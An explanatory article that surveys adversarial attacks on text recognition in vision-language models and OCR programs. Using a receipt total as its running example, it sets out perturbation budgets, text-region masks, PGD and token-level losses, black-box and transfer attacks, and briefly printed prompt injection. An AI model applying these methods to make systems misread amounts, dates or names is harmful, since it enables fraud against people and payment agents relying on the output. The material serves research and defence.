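# Adversarial attacks on text recognition in multimodal models

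## How multimodal models read text and how images can mislead them

An adversarial attack on text recognition is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that makes a machine misread the text in it, while people still read the text correctly. The machine is increasingly a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a text prompt and generates text. For decades, separate programs performed optical character recognition (OCR), which turns text in an image into machine-readable characters. A VLM can do OCR itself and answer questions about the page in the same step.

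The attacks are older than these models. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too faint to notice could flip the output of an otherwise accurate neural network, and in 2018 Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov applied the idea to OCR programs. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) sketches this history. How such a change affects a model depends on how the model turns pixels into words, which is easiest to see by following one document through the process.

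### One receipt, from pixels to words

Suppose someone photographs a restaurant receipt on a table. The image is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and the total, 48.10, is on the last line in digits 24 pixels high. An expense program sends the image to a VLM and asks for the total.

Before the model processes the photograph, the service fits it to its own size limits. Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out these limits for several vendors in *Know When to Zoom*. Anthropic's recent Claude models would receive this photograph at 2,212 by 1,659 pixels, which leaves the digits about 13 pixels high. The OpenAI models in the study keep it at full size by default, but their "high" setting shrinks it to 1,824 by 1,368 pixels, which leaves the digits 11 pixels high. Other models cut a large image into tiles. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) describes one that independently encodes up to 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and adds a shrunken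 copy of the whole image.

The rest happens in three parts. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes them for a compact document model from Tencent: a vision encoder that accepts images of up to 4K resolution, a connector that compresses the encoder's output, and a language model with half a billion parameters that writes the answer. The encoder first divides the image into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the patches are 16 pixels wide, and the connector merges each two-by-two block into one vector (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). This merged vector is a visual token, which represents one small area of the image, here 32 by 32 pixels. At full size, the photograph becomes a grid of 125 by 94 tokens, or 11,750. The total shown in the photograph takes up two or three of them. The grid isn't aligned with the lettering,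 so a boundary between tokens may run through the 8.

At first each vector describes only its own patch. Self-attention changes that. In every layer of the encoder, the model computes a query vector qᵢ from patch i, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ from every patch j. It compares query with key and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

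Here d is the length of the query vector. The layer then adds the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ to patch i's existing vector. After a few layers, the vector for the patch with the 8 contains information about the digits beside it, the word TOTAL, and in principle a coffee stain in the far corner. This mixing helps the model read a digit as part of a number, but it also means that changing pixels elsewhere in the image can alter the representation of text whose own pixels are unchanged. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, exploited this kind of dependence by altering only a corner of an invoice to change a model's answers about the rest of it.

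Some encoders limit which parts of an image can exchange information. Swin Transformer, covered in the survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), computes attention within windows to reduce computation at page scale, and a tiled model encodes each tile separately. This limit applies only within the encoder, because the language model attends to all the visual tokens together with the prompt. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), these tokens enter the language model's input just as word vectors do. Qwen3-VL also sends features from three levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

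The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. With x for the image, p for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x, p) = Πₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, p)

After writing "4", the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token and, in the simplest scheme, picks the highest-scoring one. It misreads 48.10 as 43.10 if "3" scores even slightly higher than "8" at this step. HunyuanOCR-1.5 speeds up decoding with a small draft model that proposes blocks of tokens, but the main model still verifies them, so the output probabilities stay the same.

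Multimodal models use earlier words as well as pixels to read text. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, note that "Calories" almost always follows "Nutrition Facts", and a model that has learned this can fill in a blurred word. Li, Ma and colleagues say that when the visual evidence is weak, a model may rely on such patterns and write text that is not on the page. Context helps little with amounts, dates and surnames. Nothing in ordinary English makes 48.10 more likely than 43.10, so the model has to rely almost entirely on the digits on the page.

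### When a separate OCR program reads first

The older arrangement reads text in separate stages. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from Baidu. One network locates the text in the image. A second takes each line as a strip 48 pixels high, collapses the height to leave a left-to-right sequence of vectors, and predicts the characters in parallel. It uses connectionist temporal classification, which assigns a character or a blank to each position, merges repeats and drops the blanks. If a language model follows, it receives the string "TOTAL 48.10", perhaps with coordinates, but not the photograph.

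A misreading by the recogniser helps an attacker because it reaches the language model as plain text, with nothing to check it against. This is known as error propagation, and it was one motive for models that skip the separate program. But the recogniser receives only the strip, so pixels elsewhere in the photograph can affect its reading of the total only through the detector, for instance if the detector misses the line or crops it badly. In a VLM that takes in the whole page, pixels anywhere on the page can affect the reading directly.

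Models without a separate OCR stage are called "OCR-free". Donut and Pix2Struct are early examples, and attack researchers still target them because both are small and open. Hybrid systems fall between the two designs, with a layout stage that picks out regions and a VLM that reads each crop. None of these designs has displaced the others. On OmniDocBench, a test of full-page transcription, Li, Ma and colleagues report scores of 83.76 to 93.70 for general-purpose VLMs and 93.26 to 96.91 for specialised and hybrid systems. Zhang and colleagues claim that PP-OCRv6, with at most 34.5 million parameters, recognises text better than Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5.5, though on a benchmark built by Baidu, which also developed PP-OCRv6.

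### Why small print depends on resolution

A letter that covers few pixels after resizing gives the encoder little information. Vohra and Xu measured this by testing models on random five-character codes, printed in black on white at ten sizes, on plain backgrounds of increasing width. On a background 1,024 pixels wide, every model could read half the codes at a letter height of 6 pixels or less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed a height of 4.2 pixels at that width but 12.0 pixels on a background 8,000 pixels wide, because the service shrank the image before it reached the model. The study also compared Claude's current image size limit with an older, tighter one. If shrinking fully explains the effect, letters should need to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit. The measured ratios on the largest background were 1.73 and 1.78.

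Image shrinking does not fully explain the results for every model. The readable size for Qwen3.8 grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across backgrounds that its host does not shrink. Text is also harder to read outside clean print. Tang and Shin find that VLM reading degrades at a height of about 5 pixels for clean digital text and about 20 for text filmed in ordinary surroundings. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B's recognition falls steeply, from 86% to 49%, as character height drops from 15 to 9 pixels. The receipt's digits, at 11 to 13 pixels after resizing, would fall within that range.

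Vendors shrink images because each token takes computing time, and doubling both sides of an image quadruples the number of patches. The two ways of taking in large images differ in how much the token count rises. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, found that it grows substantially with image size in the QwenVL family and changes little in InternVL. Older encoders shrank images much further. CLIP, in the configuration that *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) lists, takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and produces 196 tokens. At that image size, the receipt's digits would be less than two pixels high.

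Models also respond differently when a detail has been lost. Vohra and Xu found that, on questions about real photographs, Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of such cases and Claude in 5% to 9%. A wrong reading therefore doesn't prove that someone attacked the image. Anything an attacker adds to the photograph is resized along with the print, and resampling can blur away a fine pattern.

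### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. The perturbation is the difference between them, pixel by pixel: δ = x′ − x. Researchers usually cap it with a perturbation budget ε, the most that any single pixel value may change:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and papers often write the budget as a fraction of 255. With ε = 16/255, a value of 200 may become anything from 184 to 216. A value of 250, typical of white paper, may become anything from 234 to 255, the maximum. The budget limits each value separately but doesn't limit how many change. The receipt photograph has 36 million values (three colours for each of 12 million pixels), and a perturbation may change each of them by up to 16 unless a mask excludes some.

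Budgets vary so much between studies that their results are hard to compare. Sun and colleagues use 4, 8 and 16/255. Pintore and colleagues allow changes of 8 levels over a whole page against Pix2Struct, 32 against Donut, and 96 when they confine the change to a small corner patch.

How the attacker finds δ depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make a given output more likely. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, though some services include confidence scores, which help. Sun and colleagues address the hardest case, in which the model returns only text. Their method changes the image slightly in random directions and compares the returned strings to estimate which direction to follow, using up to 181 queries per page. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal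 Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal models of all kinds, of which 36 are black-box, 16 are white-box and 13 involve partial or mixed access.

An attacker without access to a closed model's gradients can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model whose gradients are fully available. If the altered image also fools the closed model, the perturbation transfers. This could work because models from different companies can build on the same pretrained encoder, as Qwen3-VL and the first HunyuanOCR do with SigLIP 2, according to their technical reports. Jain and colleagues argue that VLMs inherit the weaknesses of their pretrained encoders. However, neither technical report tests transfer, and Sun and colleagues consider it unreliable against a model as specialised as a document reader.

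Finally, attacks differ in their goal. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, so the receipt's total may come back as 43.10, 1.99 or gibberish. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong output, such as 481.00. Targeted attacks are generally harder, and the early results of Sun and colleagues on DeepSeek-OCR illustrate the gap. In their most striking untargeted example, the transcription grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model fell into a loop. In a targeted run on another page, the requested phrase never appeared, and the output only ended early.

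### Measuring a misreading

Two of the three measures that recur in this literature are based on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another.

Character error rate (CER) divides this distance by the length of the correct text. Reading 48.10 as 43.10 is one error in five characters, a CER of 20%. The rate can exceed 100% when the output is longer than the correct text. The looping page above, for example, has a CER of more than 250% against its original transcription.

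Average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) suits questions with short answers. Each answer scores 1 minus its normalised distance, which is the Levenshtein distance between it and the correct answer divided by the length of the longer string. Scores below a threshold, usually 0.5, become 0, and the ANLS is the mean of the resulting scores. If a model answers 43.10 when the correct answer is 48.10 (0.8), gets a date right (1) and gives an entirely wrong name (0), its ANLS is 0.6.

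Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases that meet a study's stated criterion. If a model returns the attacker's chosen total for 30 of 100 altered receipts, the rate is 30%. The rate depends heavily on the criterion. For an untargeted attack on a single answer, Pintore and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer, so one wrong digit is a success. Sun and colleagues require a non-empty transcription whose similarity to the original is at most 0.05, on a scale where identical strings score 1. None of their nine pilot pages met this criterion, nor would a page whose only error was the total.

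These metrics all count characters or cases, so they don't measure how far off a misread amount is. Reading 48.10 as 4810 gives a CER of 20% and a similarity of 0.8, the same as reading it as 43.10, but makes the amount a hundred times too large. Such errors matter when software acts on the output without anyone checking the image. Pintore and colleagues point to the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents start financial transactions. A wrong total there can lead to a wrong payment. A misread date can make an invoice look overdue or move an expense into another tax year, and a misread name can attach a contract to the wrong person. A program can easily reject a transcription that repeats one paragraph for pages, but a plausible wrong total such as 43.10 is harder to detect.

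## What counts as a text-region perturbation

To make a model read 48.10 as 43.10, an attacker could change all 12 million pixels of the receipt photograph or only the few thousand in and around the total. If the changes stay within that small area, they form a text-region perturbation. The altered image is then

x′ = clip(x + M ⊙ δ)

where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and Mᵢ = 0 everywhere outside the text region.

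As before, x is the original image and ε the budget, but δ is now the change the attacker proposes before masking and clipping. M is the mask, an array of ones and zeros with the same dimensions as the image. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which keeps the proposed change where the mask is one and sets it to zero elsewhere. The clip function sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 255 to 255.

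A grey image of four by four pixels, with ε = 16, shows all of this at once:

```
      x                 M              δ                    x′
250 250 250 250      0 0 0 0     +16 -16  +9  -4     250 250 250 250
250  30 250 250      0 1 1 0      -7 +16 -16 +16     250  46 234 250
250  10 252 250      0 1 1 0     +12 -16 +16  -8     250   0 255 250
250 250 250 250      0 0 0 0     -16  +5 -16 +16     250 250 250 250
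```

The text region is the block of four pixels in the middle, with two pixels of dark ink on the left and two of white paper on the right. In its upper row, both pixels change by the full amount in δ. In its lower row, the ink starts at 10 and can fall only to 0, while the paper starts at 252 and can rise only to 255. The other twelve pixels keep their values, although δ has entries for them too. The perturbation is x′ − x, the change left after masking and clipping, which is +16 and −16 in the upper row, −10 and +3 in the lower row, and 0 elsewhere. Clipping matters more on documents than on ordinary photographs because black ink and white paper are already close to the limits of the pixel range.

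If every entry of M is one, the result is a whole-image perturbation. Sun and colleagues' attack on DeepSeek-OCR uses no mask. It limits each change to ±ε and clips to the valid range. *Omni-Attack* (2026), an attack on commercial VLMs, applies the same two limits but changes only pixels inside a chosen box. *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020), an attack on an OCR program, multiplies every update by a mask because scattered changes are easy to see on a clean white page.

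The formula describes the image before it is saved. Sun and colleagues store each altered page as a JPEG, which compresses pixels in 8-by-8 blocks, so a change just inside the edge of a text region can spill a few pixels past it. Resizing also blends neighbouring pixels. A perturbation that was exactly zero outside the region when the attacker computed it may therefore be small but nonzero there when the model receives the image.

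### Which pixels belong to the text

A perturbation's support is the set of pixels it may change, and "the text region" can mean several different supports. The simplest is a box around the words. If a text detector draws a 72-by-24-pixel box around "48.10", the attacker can change 1,728 pixels, about 0.014% of the photograph.

A box with a margin is larger than it sounds. *Omni-Attack* extends the box on every side by

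R = min(width, height) / 2

which is 12 pixels for this total. The support grows to 96 by 48 pixels, or 4,608 in all. The study also tries the exact box, a margin of twice the shorter side, and the whole image. With the wider margin, the support around the total would be 168 by 120 pixels and would probably take in part of the line above. A perturbation can thus be "confined to the text region" and still change the pixels of other words, so a study needs to state its margin.

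A paper also needs to state how it chose the words. For a question such as the date of a receipt, *Omni-Attack* runs a text detector, removes each detected box in turn and asks a VLM the question again. A box is relevant if removing it stops the model from answering correctly. The text region therefore depends on the question as well as the image.

The narrowest support is the strokes alone. A program can find them by thresholding, which means treating every pixel darker than some value as ink. Chen and colleagues also use a threshold, but to keep a grey overlay off the letters. With a strokes-only mask, the attacker can fade the left side of an 8 so that it looks slightly more like a 3, but can't darken the paper at the open side of a 3 to make it look like an 8, which a box would allow.

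Noise on the blank paper between two digits counts as a text-region perturbation if the support is the box around the text, but not if it is the strokes. The box is the more useful choice for VLMs. In a model whose visual tokens each cover 32 by 32 pixels, a token that contains a digit 24 pixels high must also contain paper, so noise on the paper changes that token too. Blank paper can also matter to conventional OCR. In *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, Deng and Dong (2023) protect text from unauthorised copying by changing only the background behind it, and they report that this defeats OCR.

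### Attacks that look similar

An adversarial patch is also confined to part of the image, but usually has no limit on how much each pixel may change. Sun and colleagues describe the original 2017 version as a small, visible region that an attacker can print and place in the physical world. It can go anywhere, including far from any text. Chen and colleagues point out that a dense page often has no open space for one. The corner patch that Pintore and colleagues put on invoices had such a limit, but it isn't a text-region perturbation because the text it affected was elsewhere.

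Attackers can also put misleading words in front of the camera. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, print instructions on ordinary objects such as posters and bags, and report success rates of up to 98% across ten models. They define their method as visual insertion "rather than pixel-level perturbation". The model reads the added words correctly, as a passer-by would, but wrongly treats them as instructions. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on VLMs, likewise lists typography and visual perturbation as separate methods.

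Random noise of up to 16 levels inside the box also satisfies the formula, which doesn't specify where δ comes from. A perturbation is an attack only if someone chose δ for its effect on the model's output. Random noise with the same budget and mask is therefore a natural control. If it changes the reading as often as the computed perturbation does, computing the perturbation gave no advantage. Blur usually fails the definition, because softening the edge of a black letter on white paper changes the pixels there by far more than 16 levels.

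The word "adversarial" can also be confusing. *ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text that people can read and models often can't, such as mirrored, tiny or low-contrast lettering. On its benchmark of 383 real-world images, GPT-5.1 answered 26.5% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 45.2%. The models did fail to read the text, but the benchmark has no unaltered original for each image, so there is no perturbation to measure.

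### Accents that people read past

A different attack changes the characters before they become an image. Programs that process text as character codes are vulnerable to invisible or look-alike characters. One remedy is to draw the text as an image and have a model read it, so that text that looks the same gives the same result. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing et al., 2023) attacks this remedy with combining diacritical marks, Unicode characters that add an accent, hook or tilde to the preceding letter. The attacker chooses up to five marks and where to insert them, and the font determines the pixels.

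The search begins with 32 random lists of marks and positions. In each of ten rounds, the program makes a variant of every list by mixing in entries from others, and keeps the variant if it damages the model's output more. The method needs no gradients, though against a classifier it does use the probability of the correct class. Boucher and colleagues generated 500 examples for each budget from zero to five marks, with these results:

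| System | Task and measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR | Transcription, edit distance (lower is better) | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR, then FairSeq | English–French translation, chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR, then IBM's classifier | Detecting toxic comments, % correct | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| FairSeq reading images directly | German–English translation, chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE | Question answering, F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

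TrOCR is an OCR model from Microsoft, chrF scores a translation by its character overlap with a reference, and F1 here measures overlap with the correct answer. Two marks were enough to push the toxicity classifier below 50%. TrOCR's output moved away from both the plain sentence and the accented one, so it neither ignored the marks nor transcribed them as accents. CANINE had the largest fall, but it works on character codes and never receives an image, so its result is not evidence about vision. The other four systems read rendered text, but none is a general-purpose VLM like those in use today.

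The study stands out because it also tested people. Boucher and colleagues recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all with at least a US high-school education, and kept 194 after removing six identical low-quality responses. Participants retyped short sentences without the marks and judged whether each of twelve other sentences was toxic. Retyping accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 97.9%, though the paper lists five such sentences and gives this range for three. Between 93.8% and 99.0% of participants correctly labelled each of the six comments that the attacked classifier got wrong. The lowest human score was 80.4%, for "this band sucks anyways", where participants may well have disagreed about what counts as toxic.

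This is good evidence that people can read past a few stray accents, but weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted, because the instructions showed an accented sentence with its plain version. Boucher and colleagues report no comparison with unmarked sentences, so the ordinary rate of typing errors is unknown. Some mistakes, such as "tube" for "tub", do look like effects of the marks. The sentences were also short and in plain English, where context helps, so a mark on a digit in an invoice would be a harder test.

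These marks resemble a text-region perturbation in location, since they sit on, above or below the letters, but they differ in size, because a black accent on white paper can change a pixel by as much as 255 levels. The defences also differ. Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting combining marks from the character codes before drawing the text, but this doesn't work on a photographed receipt, which has no character codes.

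*Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen Tien and Le, 2025) combines changes to the text with changes to its position. The attacks target models such as LayoutLMv3, which receive the words from an OCR program, a bounding box marking each word's position on the page, and often the page image. The attacker may move a box as long as the overlap of the old and new boxes is at least 60% of the area they cover together, so a box 100 pixels wide can slide 25 pixels sideways. The attacker may also replace 10% of the characters, move the pixels along with the box, and add an effect such as blur or shadow.

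Shifting the line boxes on a scanned form is not a text-region perturbation, even when the attack also changes pixels and text. Moving only a word's box changes no pixels, and moving the word's pixels across the page has no per-pixel budget. On a set of scanned forms, optimised box shifts alone lowered LayoutLMv3's F1 score for information extraction by 13.3 points. Combining them with pixel and text changes lowered it by 29.2 points, but random shifts in the same combination lowered it by 28.9 points, so most of that effect did not come from optimising the shifts. An attacker who can edit an OCR program's output also has more direct options than misleading a model about its layout.

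### What people must still read

The formula limits where and how much the image changes, but not what the result looks like to a person. That needs a separate criterion, which the OCR literature had early on. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made the OCR program Tesseract misread words as their antonyms through changes that "do not change the meaning of the text to a human reader". Their formula penalises the total squared change, with no mask or per-pixel budget, but the changes still fall within the few words under attack.

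Write H(x) for the text that people read in an image and F(x) for the text that the model reads. Suppose the model was right to begin with, so F(x) = H(x). The perturbation is an attack on text recognition if

H(x′) = H(x) but F(x′) ≠ H(x)

A text-region perturbation may be noticeable as long as people still read the same text. The accents that Boucher and colleagues add to text are plainly visible but meet this criterion for most readers.

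Repainting a digit in an editing program doesn't count as a text-region perturbation, because it changes what people read. If someone turns the 8 in 48.10 into a clear 3, a model that answers 43.10 has read the image correctly. This is forgery, and a model that reads better would not prevent it. The budget ε usually rules out such edits too, since erasing black ink from white paper means changing pixels by more than 200 levels. But a small budget doesn't guarantee that people still read the original. On a faded receipt, the ink might be at 236 and the paper at 250. With ε = 16, an attacker can erase the left-hand strokes of the 8 by raising them to 250. This is still forgery, even though every change is inside the box and within the budget. Sun and colleagues rely on a small ε to keep the page identical to a human reader, which is reasonable for crisp black print but unsafe for faint print.

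A grey watermark across a word makes it unclear which image to count as the original. People can still read the word, so the watermark meets the criterion, but it darkens white paper by far more than a typical ε when measured from the clean page. Chen and colleagues first place a plain watermark and then compute further changes within it. If a company stamps DRAFT on all its invoices, the stamped page is the sensible original, and small changes inside the stamp can fit the definition where they overlap the text box. They don't fit if the attacker added the stamp, because the original is then the clean page and the stamp counts as part of the change.

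The criterion can't be applied to print that is already ambiguous, because H(x) has no single value. Researchers can avoid this problem by screening the images beforehand. Cao and colleagues had two people annotate every image independently and kept only the regions on which they agreed. Agreement between two annotators doesn't show that everyone would read the text the same way, but it removes the worst cases. A stricter test would be to show one group of people the original image and another group the altered one, then compare what share of each group reads each value. If six in ten people in each group read a smudged total as 48.10, the perturbation has made no difference to people. Even so, a model that switches from 48.10 to 43.10 has only moved from the majority's reading to one that some people already had.

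## How an optimised perturbation changes the transcribed text

An attacker with access to the model's gradients can use them to find changes that make the model misread an image. Starting from the original image, the attacker repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, computes how each pixel the mask allows them to change affects that distance, moves each of those pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget.

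### The optimisation loop

The distance from the desired output is a number called the loss, L. The standard loop for lowering it is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · M ⊙ sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps and α is the step size. The gradient ∇L(xₖ) has one entry for every pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and the mask M sets the step to zero outside the permitted area. Π is the projection back into the budget and the valid pixel range:

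Π(z) = clip( x + clip(z − x, −ε, ε), 0, 255 )

With α = 2 and ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 200 and darkens at every step reaches 184 after eight steps. The ninth step would take it to 182, but the projection returns it to 184. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead measures the loss against the correct text and changes the pixels to increase it.

The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the budget limits the change to each value separately. For a small change δ, the loss changes by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for value i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the loss falls most when every value moves by the full ε against the sign of its gradient, however small that gradient is. The reduction is then about ε Σ|gᵢ|, summed over all the editable values.

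Changes too small to notice can alter the transcribed text because their effects add up across many pixels. The box around the receipt's total, including a margin, covers 96 by 48 pixels, or 13,824 values in three colours. Suppose that changing any one value by one level shifts the score of "3" relative to "8" by only 0.00005. Changing all of them by 16 levels in the right directions shifts it by 11, enough to reverse almost any reading. Random changes of 16 levels would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only 0.09.

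Real models are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image does. *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes PGD as a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that takes one large step. Recomputing the gradient after each small step lets the attacker adjust the direction of the next one. White paper also limits how much the attack can gain by brightening pixels, since a value of 250 can rise by only 5 before reaching the maximum of 255. Guo and colleagues explain that, for this reason, one version of the watermark attack FAWA keeps only the steps that darken pixels.

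The gradient has to pass backwards through every operation between the pixels and the output, including resizing. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham (2023) had to write their own version of TrOCR's image preprocessing because the supplied one did not pass gradients back.

### How one flipped word alters the next

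Suppose a form has a field that reads "not yet", and a toy model has only two candidates for each word. For the first word, it gives "not" a score of 2.0 and "now" a score of 1.8. The scores for the second word depend on both the pixels and the first word. After "not", the model scores "yet" at 3.0 and "set" at 1.0. After "now", it scores "yet" at 1.0 and "set" at 2.0.

A perturbation lowers the score of "not" by 0.15 and raises that of "now" by the same amount. It doesn't touch any score for the second word. Turning the scores into probabilities and multiplying them gives:

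| Output | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| not yet | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| not set | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| now yet | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| now set | 0.33 | 0.38 |

After the perturbation, a model that always writes the highest-scoring word begins with "now" and continues with "set". Both words are wrong, although the perturbation affected only the first. "Not yet" is still the most probable output overall, but the model has already written "now" and can't change it. Beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial answers and compares their total probabilities, would still return "not yet". To defeat it, the attacker must make the wrong string the most probable overall.

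The usual loss for a targeted attack of this kind is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target string, y*:

L = −Σₜ log P(y*ₜ | y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁, x′, p)

The attacker computes each loss term with the target's earlier words as context, so they can compute the term for "set" after "now" even while the model still writes "not". In the example, the perturbation lowers the loss for "now set" from 1.11 to 0.96. If the target is the text of a receipt with 48.10 changed to 43.10, the terms for the text before the changed digit are already close to zero. The attacker has to reduce the term for "3" without letting the others grow.

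### Attacks on line recognisers

The first losses for text recognition came from conventional OCR, where the output isn't a chain of dependent words. Because a recogniser based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) merges repeats and drops blanks, many sequences of predictions, called alignments, can produce the same text. With three positions, five alignments give the word "to": tto, too, t–o, to– and –to, where the dash is a blank. The probability of a text t is the sum over all its alignments, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this sum:

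P(t | x) = Σₐ Πᵢ P(aᵢ | x), L = −log P(t | x)

Training uses this loss with the correct text. In 2018, Song and Shmatikov used it with the wrong text to attack Tesseract, whose recogniser makes one prediction for every three pixels of line width. They minimised

c · L(t′) + ‖x − x′‖²

where t′ is the target text and c sets the balance between reaching it and keeping the total squared change small. With c at 20, they ran 1,000 steps on each word.

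The test used 120 pairs of antonyms in 16 font styles. Tesseract returned the antonym for 79% of the words in plain Courier and for more than 90% in most other styles, with a maximum of 97%. The words in each pair were chosen to look alike, such as "hire" and "fire" or "overtly" and "covertly". Words of up to five letters could differ from their antonyms by at most two edits, and the longest words by at most four. The results therefore don't show that an attacker could turn a word into any other word.

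The attack also worked on sample documents. In one email, Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21", "5 minutes" as "50 minutes", and the sender's name, Terry, as Jerry. Such errors also affected programs that used the OCR output. The accuracy of a program that classified 250 film reviews as positive or negative fell from 100% to 0%, though Song and Shmatikov had picked reviews for which swapping the same words in the plain text already changed the program's classification.

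Song and Shmatikov had to compute each perturbation on the full line of text, then put the altered line back into the page. Pasting in precomputed images of altered letters failed because Tesseract's network passes information along the line in both directions, so its internal representation of a letter depends on the letters around it. A change that makes the "in" of "include" read as "ex" may have no such effect on "internally". An altered word image also cannot simply be moved from one document to another. A mask can restrict the changes to one word, but the calculation still depends on the rest of the context, which in a VLM includes the rest of the page and the prompt.

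The perturbations didn't work on other OCR programs. OCRopus turns every pixel black or white before reading the text, which removes nearly all of the change. For example, a background pixel darkened from 250 to 234 still becomes white. Older versions of Tesseract, which cut the line into separate characters, were also unaffected.

Song and Shmatikov produced an image of "superiority" that Tesseract read as "inferiority" after printing and scanning, but the perturbation had to be about five times the usual size, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Tesseract rejects noisy images without returning any text, and it rejected most images with changes large enough to survive printing and scanning.

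### Losses on individual tokens

TrOCR replaced CTC with a language-model decoder that generates text one token at a time, as a VLM does. In 2023, Beerens and Higham perturbed an image of a handwritten line from Isaac Asimov, "A robot may not injure a human being", and TrOCR transcribed it as "A robot may now injure a human being".

Their most successful targeted loss compares scores directly, a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had developed for image classifiers. With sₜ(k) for the model's score for token k at position t, the loss is

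L = Σₜ max( 0, maxₖ≠y*ₜ sₜ(k) − sₜ(y*ₜ) )

At each position, this loss measures how far the target token's score is below the highest score of any other token, and it is zero once the target scores highest. In the toy example, with the target words as context, the loss starts at 0.2, all of it from the first word, and reaches zero as soon as "now" scores higher than "not". The attack can then stop. The negative log probability would keep falling as the target's lead grew, so minimising it would use more of the perturbation on words that already match the target.

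Beerens and Higham tested the attack on 1,861 handwriting images from 128 writers. For each image, they picked one token at random and tried to replace it with the model's tenth most likely choice. The score-comparing loss, combined with a penalty on the size of the change to the image, succeeded on 25.7% of images. FGSM succeeded on 8.5%, and a third method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the problem, succeeded on 8.4%. So the famous sentence was an easier case than most, since "now" is a plausible reading of a handwritten "not". The tests used the smallest TrOCR model, with 62 million parameters, and did not include printed text.

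Untargeted attacks did far more damage, raising the character error rate above 100% with perturbations that the two researchers describe as invisible. When the perturbation was about a thousandth of the image's overall magnitude, the output still resembled the page, with "Thetans" read as "Rhetau". At ten times that size, the output had no connection to the handwriting. At a hundred times the first size, TrOCR wrote part of the alphabet and then repeated "k /".

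Some of this gap exists because an untargeted attack can succeed in more ways than a targeted one. Guo and colleagues describe an untargeted loss from 2021 that falls to about zero as soon as the correct choice for any one character no longer scores highest. An attacker who wants any misreading of 48.10 can change whichever of the five characters is easiest to change, but one who wants 43.10 must change the second character and preserve the other four.

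The same token losses carry over to general VLMs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, tried to make four open models produce an exact sentence, whatever the image showed. The method, VMA, maximises the probability of the target string. They first tried PGD on LLaVA and could not force the output. They attribute this to the long chain of conditional probabilities and to the abrupt cut-offs of the projection, and replaced both the step and the projection. Each pixel value became

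x′ = x_low + σ(z) · (x_high − x_low)

where x_low and x_high are the lowest and highest values that the budget allows, and σ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The attacker can change z freely, and x′ never leaves the permitted range. The updates came from Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step for each value separately.

The test combined five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences, for 500 cases per model. Success rates for individual prompts ranged from 78% to 100% and averaged about 90%. GPT-4o judged whether each output met the criterion. The figures for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are the same for four of the five prompts, which is odd for two unrelated models and calls for some caution about the exact numbers.

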